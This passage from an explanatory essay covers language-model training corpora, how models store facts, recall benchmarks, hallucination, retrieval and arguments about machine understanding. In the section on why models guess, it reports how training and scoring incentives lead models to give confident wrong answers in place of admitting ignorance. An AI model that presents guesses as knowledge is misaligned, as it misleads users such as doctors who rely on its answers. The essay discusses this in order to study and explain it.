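The same corpus equals only about 6 per cent of the 510 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for the indexed web, and about 1 per cent of their estimate for the whole internet. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that machines have read a small part of what people have written.

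But developers leave most of the web out on purpose. Much of it is duplicated, as when hundreds of websites print the same press release, and much of the rest is spam, lists of product names or machine-translated nonsense. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from experiments with filtering that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. For a web of 510 trillion tokens, that is between 51 and 204 trillion, and DeepSeek's corpus equals between a sixth and two thirds of it. If the web is as small as the low end of their interval for its size, developers may already have used nearly all of the good text.

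The filters in this research also favor text that improves a model's test scores when the model trains on it, which is different from selecting for knowledge. They may well accept a fluent article full of false claims, and will probably reject a badly scanned parish register, even though it might be the only evidence that somebody existed.

*Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's own summary of this research, estimates the "effective stock" of public text at 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The estimate includes an upward adjustment for training on the same documents several times, so it doesn't measure the quantity of text alone. Repeated training may help a model remember a fact, but it adds no new information.

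The forecast assumed that training corpora would keep growing about 2.4-fold each year. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so at that rate the largest corpus of 2026 would have more than 80 trillion, well above the largest published total. Growth may have slowed, or the companies with the largest corpora may not disclose their size. Anyone who wants a machine to read everything would be aiming to run out of text, even though that would be a problem for developers who rely on more text to improve their models.

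Developers now add machine-written text on purpose, which makes the totals even harder to interpret. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip company Nvidia, describes collections of machine-written text on law and on factual recall. In a test on a smaller model, adding the legal collections raised the average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. This suggests that models can learn a subject better when another machine has restated it, but the restatements contain no new court decisions. Motif 3 takes about 70 per cent of its corpus from Nvidia's collections, so adding its total to Nvidia's would count a lot of the same text twice.

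Machine-written text also ends up on the web without anybody planning to train on it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's systems were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. That is more than three times the number of words in all the world's books, assuming 80,000 words per book. Most of this text goes to private users, but as more of it reaches public pages, the size of a corpus will become a less reliable measure of how much human writing a machine has read.

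In the table, the token counts for books and papers depend on the average lengths assumed above.

| Kind of record | Estimated size | Share open to machines | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 130 million in 2010, counting editions separately (Taycher); 14 to 32 trillion tokens | Google had scanned about a third by 2019; others must buy copies or use library releases | Copyright, and rare books that nobody has scanned |
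| Research papers | More than 200 million works; about 1.3 trillion tokens | Most abstracts, but far fewer full texts | Paywalls |
| Public web | 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion (Villalobos and colleagues) | Most of it, though only 10 to 40 per cent is useful for training | Duplication and poor quality |
| Closed platforms and private messages | About 1,000 trillion tokens each (Villalobos and colleagues) | Very little, except to the companies that own them | Privacy and divided ownership |
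| Scientific databases | No overall figure; more than 200 million predicted protein structures in one database (King) | Much of it, through queries | Data that makes sense only to someone who knows how to read it |
| Archives | Unknown; more than ten billion pages in the US National Archives alone | A small percentage | Paper that nobody has scanned |
| Trade and state secrets | Unknown | None, except to their owners | Secrecy |

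## How does a machine store what it reads, and how much can it recall correctly?

A language model keeps only its parameters, not the documents it read, so nobody can open it and find a particular page. Earlier reading machines stored knowledge as separate statements or whole documents that a programmer could inspect and correct.

### Cyc, SNOWY and Watson

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Texas in 1984. Rather than have the program learn by reading, his staff typed in facts and rules one at a time in a logical language. Many were too obvious for any encyclopaedia to include, such as that dead people don't buy things. Lenat hoped that a program with enough common sense could eventually read and learn the rest on its own. The staff entered millions of rules over more than thirty years, but Cyc never could read an encyclopaedia unaided.

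SNOWY could learn from ordinary text, though mostly about animals. *Acquiring Knowledge From Encyclopedic Texts*, by Gomez, Hull and Segami, describes how the program read unedited articles from the *World Book Encyclopedia* in 1993 and 1994 and learned what animals eat, where they live and which groups they belong to. SNOWY started with 1,243 concepts that its programmers had entered by hand and just over 300 rules for working out what a verb meant. It picked out sentences on its topics, analysed their grammar, and stored each fact, such as that crowned eagles eat monkeys, as a link between concepts.

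Encyclopaedias describe diets in many ways, so the programmers also gave SNOWY rules for inferring what an animal eats. For example, an animal that digs out another probably eats it. SNOWY used this rule to infer that bears eat squirrels and mice from a sentence about grizzlies digging them out with their claws. The programmers wrote separate rules for human hunters so that SNOWY would not infer that people eat the seals they kill for fur.

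SNOWY's largest test was a 16,000-word article on birds that none of its designers had read. Of the article's 114 sentences about diet, the program interpreted 32 correctly, overlooked 23, got the grammar wrong in 33, and got the grammar right but the meaning wrong in 26. It could not handle most comparisons, such as a statement that bald eagles hold a smaller territory than the golden eagles in the previous sentence. SNOWY could misread a sentence or draw a bad inference, but it did not fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible inventions. When asked what gravel is, it answered that it didn't know, and added that birds swallow gravel to help with grinding.

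IBM's Watson covered far more subjects. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* and won more money than the two combined. Kurzweil told Big Think that nobody had programmed its knowledge "fact by fact", because it had read 200 million pages of Wikipedia and other encyclopaedias. He conceded that Watson understood any one page less well than a person would, but thought the number of pages made up for it.

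Watson read documents only in a loose sense. It stored them, searched them for possible answers to each clue, and used many statistical tests to choose among those answers. This works well when the answer is a name that appears in some document near the words of the clue, but less well when the answer depends on combining several facts. Watson notoriously answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities. Kurzweil expected it to read all the medical literature and become an expert diagnostician, but IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

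### How facts get into parameters

A language model spreads each fact, such as the dose of aspirin, over many parameters instead of keeping it in a labelled field. Each parameter also helps to store many facts, because a training sentence about aspirin slightly changes a great many parameters, and sentences about other things change the same ones.

Researchers partly understand how a model stores what it reads. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and Mor Geva and colleagues showed in 2021 that some of these layers work somewhat like an index. A unit in one of these layers becomes active when the text so far matches a certain pattern, such as a mention of the Eiffel Tower followed by "is in the city of". It then makes particular next words, such as "Paris", more likely. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this in 2022 to edit single facts in a model, making it behave as if the Eiffel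 Tower were in Rome.

A model rarely stores a fact reliably after one mention, because each mention changes the model only slightly and later text partly undoes the change. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The facts were random, so a model could not guess them from general knowledge. The models reached their full capacity after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and stored about half as much after 100.

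A developer doesn't need to run through the whole corpus 1,000 times to achieve this. So many web pages mention that Washington is the capital of the United States that a single pass is enough. But an obscure chemist's birthplace may appear on only three web pages, so four passes through the corpus would show it to the model only twelve times.

Varied wording also helps a model use what it reads. In an earlier paper, the same two researchers found that models trained on only one wording of each biography could often recite it but could not answer questions about it, while models trained on several wordings could do both. This helps to explain why developers now have machines restate documents, as Nvidia did with its legal collections.

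The imaginary biographies were also unusually clean. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the models' capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 exposures, but by only about a quarter at 1,000. Junk therefore does the most harm to facts that appear rarely in the training data. Adding a label, similar to a website's name, to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss from 20-fold to two-fold. The models learned on their own which label marked useful text.

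### How much a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a well-trained model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing one birth date from the 67,200 in their data takes about 16 bits, and one imaginary person's facts come to about 47 bits, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 24 parameters to store each person's facts.

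From this measurement, they predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The prediction is much less secure than the measurement because it relies on an assumption they did not test. They estimated that these sources contain about 20 billion words, so the average word would have to add less than one bit of new factual information. That may be true, since most sentences in a textbook repeat or explain something.

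Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured something different and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings of tokens, which have no meaning or pattern, so the models could only memorise them. They knew exactly how many bits the strings contained and could calculate how many a model had stored. As they gave a model more strings, the amount it memorised rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest amount as its capacity.

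This applies only to the random strings, though it is sometimes reported as the amount of text a model can memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. A model that has learned to add, for instance, doesn't need to remember every sum it has seen.

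The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels and another family of small models. The paper emphasizes that this is the amount achieved in the experiment, and that other training might store more.

Applied to a model with a trillion parameters, 2 bits each gives

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 ÷ 8 = 250,000,000,000 bytes

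or 250 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap laptop. The other two estimates give 100 and 450 gigabytes. At four bytes a token, DeepSeek's corpus of 33 trillion tokens is about 132,000 gigabytes, more than 500 times as large. Good compression software might shrink that to a tenth of its size without losing a word, and it would still be some 50 times too big. A model of this size therefore has to lose most of what it reads.

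However, most of what the model loses is wording, and facts take up much less room. At 47 bits a person, 250 gigabytes would hold over 40 billion of the imaginary biographies, about five for every person alive. The parameters also have to store grammar, programming languages and everything else a model can do, but it seems unlikely that limited space is the main reason models lack some facts. How often a fact appears in the training text is probably more important.

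### Which facts models lose

In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues took a large set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models were much more likely to answer correctly when there were thousands of such documents than when there were only a few. Larger models did better on rare facts, but their accuracy rose slowly with size.

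*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) reports a newer test of 201 models, including many of the strongest from the first half of 2026. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions that a model can answer only from memory, such as when a particular museum was founded, and sorted them into seven tiers of difficulty using six reference models of increasing size. A model with half a billion parameters could answer the questions in the easiest tier. Only the strongest reference model could answer those in the sixth, and none could answer those in the seventh. Many of the hardest questions ask for a little-known computer scientist's specialty, along with a paper or employer to show that the model isn't guessing.

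OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 83 per cent correct across the tiers and scored 67 per cent in the sixth. In the seventh, the best models scored only 22 to 28 per cent, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped with questions of middling difficulty but not with the hardest. This makes sense, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored, though it may help the model retrieve one it did.

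Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the average score by about 16 percentage points, but the gain in the seventh tier was only about two points among models of known size. At any size, models released in 2026 scored hardly higher than models released in 2023. Small models have, however, caught up with much larger predecessors in reasoning. Li concludes that developers can find more compact ways to store a skill but not a list of unrelated facts.

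Li attributes this to the parameters' capacity, but the results fit another explanation equally well. Li's literature review cites research showing that a model with 7 billion parameters learns more facts from the same text than one with 1 billion. Larger models may know more obscure facts because they need fewer mentions to learn each one. If so, developers could also make a model more knowledgeable without enlarging it, by showing it rare facts more often.

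A low score does not always mean that a model lacks knowledge, because Li counts declining to answer as an error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5 per cent and version 4.8 scored 61.9 per cent, a drop Li attributes mainly to the later version declining to answer more often.

### Recall in 2026

A model may get an obscure fact wrong because it never read that fact. One test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) largely rules this out. Models must answer its 2,104 questions without search. The test's creators chose questions that several open models found hard, and checked that Wikipedia contains every answer. AI developers routinely train models on Wikipedia, so a model that gets one of these questions wrong has probably read the answer but did not retain it.

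*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a better-known test of recall. It consists of 1,000 short factual questions selected from an OpenAI set, with duplicates removed and wrong answers corrected. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct.

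Scores on this test are hard to compare because some models decline far more questions than others. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions when Epoch AI simply asked them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models not to decline and retired its older scores. It also suspects that the Chinese model Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions during training.

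The company Artificial Analysis takes the opposite approach and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. They meant the questions to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. For one question, a model must give the heat content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct, and 28 is wrong.

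The test produces three main figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so a model that declines everything scores 0. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. In symbols, if a model gets c questions right, p partly right and i wrong, and declines a, then

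net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = 100 × i / (p + i + a)

In the first results, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and Grok 4 to 64 per cent. Only three models had a net score above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model took the lead soon afterwards, with accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. In later editions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the spring of 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 had it in September. In October, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy.

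| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, first results | 39% (GPT-5 and Grok 4) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro | about 53% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 13 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Spring 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| October 2026, harder questions | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

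The best accuracy on the original questions rose from 39 to 67 per cent in less than a year. But the questions test little besides recall, because they have short, definite answers and a program wrote them from published sources.

The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, is not the most trustworthy. It gets 68 per cent of questions right and has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59 per cent right and only 5 per cent wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in four of Fable's answers is wrong, against roughly one in 14 of Carbon's. Somebody who can check the answers might prefer Fable because it gets more questions right, but a doctor in a hurry should probably prefer Carbon.

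A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model knows much. In September a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question. In October Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

### Why models guess

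In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that training produces such errors and that the errors persist because of how models are usually scored.

The argument about training starts from the fact that a birthday follows no pattern. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true birthdays and half are false ones chosen at random, and suppose somebody uses the model to sort them, by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the model has no way to tell the true birthdays from the false ones, it will sort many of them wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

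error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday it is about 1/364, small enough to ignore. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being well calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, statements it rates as 70 per cent likely to be true, for example, are true about 70 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the main stage of training, because training to predict the next token reduces it.

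Facts that appear only once in a corpus are the most useful warning that a model will make mistakes. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, there is about a 20 per cent chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fresh from this training should then get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

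Developers follow this stage with further training, partly to teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for this training's limited success. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the model gets for admitting ignorance. Developers who want a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

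They propose penalising wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and the model has probability p of being right. A guess then earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero, the score for not answering, only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). With a penalty of one point, which AA-Omniscience uses, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of nine points, it should be more than 90 per cent sure.

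Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proof about training doesn't apply to every model. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the proof shows only that a well-calibrated model fresh from the main stage of training will make some. The argument about rare facts doesn't cover every mistake either. When the researchers asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the question and it didn't need to remember anything.

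Some researchers think that better scoring wouldn't be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible question. This is true in much the same way that no computer program can solve every problem, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model will get the dose of a drug wrong.

A more practical objection is that people reward guessing too. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hesitant one. So a developer could fix every benchmark and still train a model to guess confidently. This objection also blames incentives, so it extends Kalai and colleagues' argument more than it contradicts it.

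The 2026 results suggest that incentives explain a lot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon appear to have had similar accuracy, though on slightly different sets of questions. Based on its published scores, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 86 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, while Carbon's rate was 11 per cent. The contents of their corpora don't easily explain such a large difference, because the two models know about as much as each other. Their developers more likely trained them to behave differently when unsure. That is possible only if a model has some indication of its own uncertainty, and *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that large models do, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

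### Looking things up

Retrieval avoids the problem of rare facts, because a search program can find a fact that appears only once. A common method is to cut the documents into passages and convert each into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The program converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. Gomez and colleagues had imagined something like retrieval for SNOWY. If a user asked which bears eat seals, the program would reply that it didn't know, read the article on bears, and then answer.

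Web search brings large gains on short factual questions. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90 per cent of the original SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with about 38 per cent for GPT-4o without search. The test suits search unusually well, because it includes only questions whose answers its writers could find on the web.

Retrieval helps most with obscure subjects. Alex Mallen and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered questions about less popular facts poorly from memory and much better with retrieved documents. On popular facts, retrieval sometimes made answers worse, because the model could answer correctly from memory but the search returned a misleading passage.

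It is also the easiest way to keep a model up to date. The parameters stop changing when training ends, so they can't contain the news that a regulator withdrew a drug last week. A developer could train the model further on the news, but Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training a finished model on new facts reduced hallucination for a while and then increased it. AA-Omniscience doesn't test recent knowledge much, since fewer than 2 per cent of its original questions concern facts first published in 2025.

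Another option is to put whole documents into the model's input. Several current models accept a million tokens, or about nine books of 80,000 words. The input then contains the exact wording, and the model doesn't depend on a search program to choose the right passage. But nine books is a tiny part of any large library, so somebody still has to choose the books. Models can also overlook things in a long input. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that the models of the time used facts at the beginning or end of their input much more reliably than facts in the middle.

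A model that can look things up still needs stored knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a question's context and abbreviations to search for the right thing. A cardiologist who asks about "PE" probably means pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and a model that searches for physical education will find nothing useful. A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. If it is confident in a wrong answer, it may not search at all, so the tendency to guess can undermine retrieval as well.

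### Does looking something up count as knowing it?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that information stored outside a person's head can sometimes count as part of what that person believes. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook and always carries it. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as automatically as other people remember it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe it before they recall it.

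Like Otto, a language model with a search program can consult its documents in seconds at any time. But Otto wrote his notebook himself and had accepted each entry as true. A model that searches the web retrieves pages that may be new to it, some of them false, and has to assess whether to rely on them.

Counting everything a machine can look up as its knowledge also weakens the comparison with people, because a pharmacologist with a search engine can look up the same pages. Those pages should then count as her knowledge too, and the machine's only advantage is that it searches and reads faster. That speed helps considerably when a question requires a thousand documents, but hardly at all when it requires one.

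For plain recall, it makes little practical difference whether the answer is remembered or looked up. A doctor who looks up the dose of aspirin gives the patient the same tablet as one who remembers it. The difference matters when nobody has asked the question. If a patient asking about aspirin mentions her ulcer only in passing, a doctor who doesn't already know that aspirin can make ulcers bleed has no reason to look up the risk.

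## Does a machine understand what it reads, and can it tell which claims are true?

A doctor who hears "ulcer" and starts to worry about aspirin understands something about aspirin. Whether a machine could understand it too involves two questions. The first, which philosophers ask, is whether anything in the machine grasps what "ulcer" means. The second, which matters more to the patient, is whether the machine can do what understanding lets a doctor do, and researchers can test that. Even a machine that passed every such test would give bad advice if it couldn't tell which of the papers it had read were wrong.

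### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside push Chinese questions under the door, and he finds the matching shapes in the rule book, copies out the characters it specifies and pushes them back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers.

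The best reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the boxes. The system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands it although none of her neurons do. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders say his head would then contain two minds, and the English-speaking one couldn't report what the Chinese-speaking one understands.

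That sounds absurd, but so does the situation Searle imagines. A language model that uses a trillion parameters does about two trillion sums to produce one token. At one sum a second, he would need more than 60,000 years for each token, so it is hard to have reliable intuitions about what would be going on in his head. His argument also applies to every program, however well it performs, so no test result could count for or against the argument.

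The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in 2020, about systems that learn only from text. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and gets very good at predicting what one of them will write, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and knows only which words tend to follow which, so it can't help. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone, because meaning connects words to something outside language.

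They sent a message like this to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got nonsense. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but they have read thousands of pages about bears, and the octopus had read only two people's messages. Their success therefore doesn't refute the argument, though the example clearly depended on how little the octopus had read.

A stronger reply is that text about the world reflects much of the world's structure, and a system may have to reconstruct that structure to predict the text well. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. The researchers could then work out where the pieces were from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that would be legal in the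 new position. The reply is weakened by the fact that the moves in Othello completely determine the position, since no fact about bears is settled that way by what people write about them. Many current models also learn from images, so the octopus argument no longer describes them very well.

### What a reader has to add

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more interested in what readers can do. Their chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, in *Rebooting AI* (2019), uses a passage from the children's book *Farmer Boy* in which a boy, Almanzo, asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook (wallet). Mr. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has. Marcus and Davis ask why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket, and whether he knew before Almanzo spoke that the wallet was gone.

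Neither answer is in the passage. A reader has to know that people keep wallets in pockets, that they can drop one without noticing, that they can feel through cloth whether something is there, and that they check urgently when they might have lost a lot of money. Writers leave this out because they expect readers to supply it. Marcus and Davis argued that a reader builds a mental model of the people, objects and events in a story and then uses the model to answer questions. They thought deep learning, the method behind language models, had no good way to do this, and they called computers "functionally illiterate".

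The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell held a similar view. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019), she pointed out that anyone who reads that Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot knows that the needle hurt and that Susan doesn't live at the doctor's office. When Mitchell tried GPT-2, it generated the claim that boiling water turns into iced water.

Language models now pass most of the tests in the chapter, which describes failures by earlier systems. Google's Talk to Books couldn't list the seven Horcruxes in the Harry Potter novels, because no indexed book listed them in one place, and couldn't name the oldest Supreme Court justice of 1980. WolframAlpha wrongly answered that Ella Fitzgerald was not alive in 1960. Siri listed three branches of McDonald's when asked for a fast-food restaurant that was not McDonald's. Nobody seems to have published results for all the tests,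 but chatbots have handled questions like these for several years.

The chapter also discusses Winograd schemas, sentences such as "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer". To know who "she" is, a reader has to know how phone calls work. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a 2022 paper that Davis and Marcus co-wrote with others, accepted that models were getting more than 90 per cent of these right but doubted that this amounted to common sense.

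Old test questions are weak evidence because the answers may be in the models' training data. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares people and models on the cases in a detective game, where players must reason from written clues. It estimates that GPT-5 scored in the top 5 per cent of human players, with 2.10 points compared with 1.10 for the older GPT-4o. This is close to what Marcus and Davis asked for, since a detective story leaves things out for the reader to infer.

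They also wanted a machine to combine information from several documents. *ResearchQA* (2026) tested eight systems on questions about scientific papers. When one passage contained the answer, every system was nearly always accurate. When the answer required several passages, the best system still scored perfectly for factual accuracy, but citation accuracy ranged from 44 to 82 per cent. Users would need to check the references of even the best system.

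### Learning a fact in one direction

Most people who learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often couldn't do the equivalent. The researchers trained GPT-3 on sets of 30 facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, with each fact in 30 different wordings. In one set the description always came before the name. The model produced the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. In another set the name came first, and the model scored 50 per cent in the training order and zero in reverse. In that reverse test, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

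The gap was smaller for real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79 per cent of a thousand celebrities, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted one right answer as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

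Models can answer reversed questions when the sentence is in their input, so retrieval mostly avoids the problem. Training on both directions also helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

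Recent models still have a milder form of the weakness. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could continue the original passage when given the text up to the crucial word. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. When GPT-5 had to answer at once, it could answer 82.9 per cent of direct questions about the facts it had stored, and 74 per cent of reversed ones. When it had time to reason first, it improved on both, and the gap fell from nine points to two.

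In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. This suggests that a model has usually learned the connection in both directions but can't always recall one item when given the other. Similarly, a student who has learned to translate French words into English will recognise *avocat* but may not be able to recall it when asked for the French for "lawyer".

It also suggests why reasoning helps. A model can list several women who went into space and check each one, which turns a reversed question into a series of direct ones. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes training a model to generate and check candidate answers in this way, but the paper still calls strict reversals from memory "a persistent challenge". The method works much better for astronauts than for the sons of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, because any man could be a candidate.

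Models don't always reason as well as they could when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling one reasoning model to think step by step raised its recall on two sets of trivia questions by just over one percentage point. The same instruction did not improve its performance in mathematics, presumably because training had already taught it to reason carefully about math problems.

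### Putting two facts together

Suppose a model reads in one document that Russ is married to Hay and in another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether it could then name the city where Russ's wife was born. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts like these and trained four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. They tested the models on the other 243.

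The models could recall the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers suspected that a model might store the facts in the wrong order. A model passes text through its layers once for each token, so it has to look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than her birthplace. The researchers forced one model to store the first fact in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, but it still failed.

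The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same document or in the question itself. They could also often combine one invented fact with one they already knew from training. A model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against drawing broad conclusions from the failures, because adding invented facts to a finished model is quite unlike the way it learned everything else.

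Tests with real facts have the opposite problem, since a model may reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because that phrase often appears near her name in its training text. They therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in that text. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5 per cent when it was a year.

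Newer models are better at combining stored facts without writing anything down. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reported in early 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro could immediately answer about 60 per cent of questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age when he died. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Its score was about 34 per cent when it had to combine three facts. However, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that models learn to combine facts this way for only some of the people or things they know about.

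A model that reasons in writing can get around this limitation if it can identify which facts to combine. The question about Tesla makes clear what to look up. But nobody points out to the model that a finding in one journal bears on a problem in another, which might help explain why machines have made few discoveries that depend on such connections.

### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names the next problem after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme but completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

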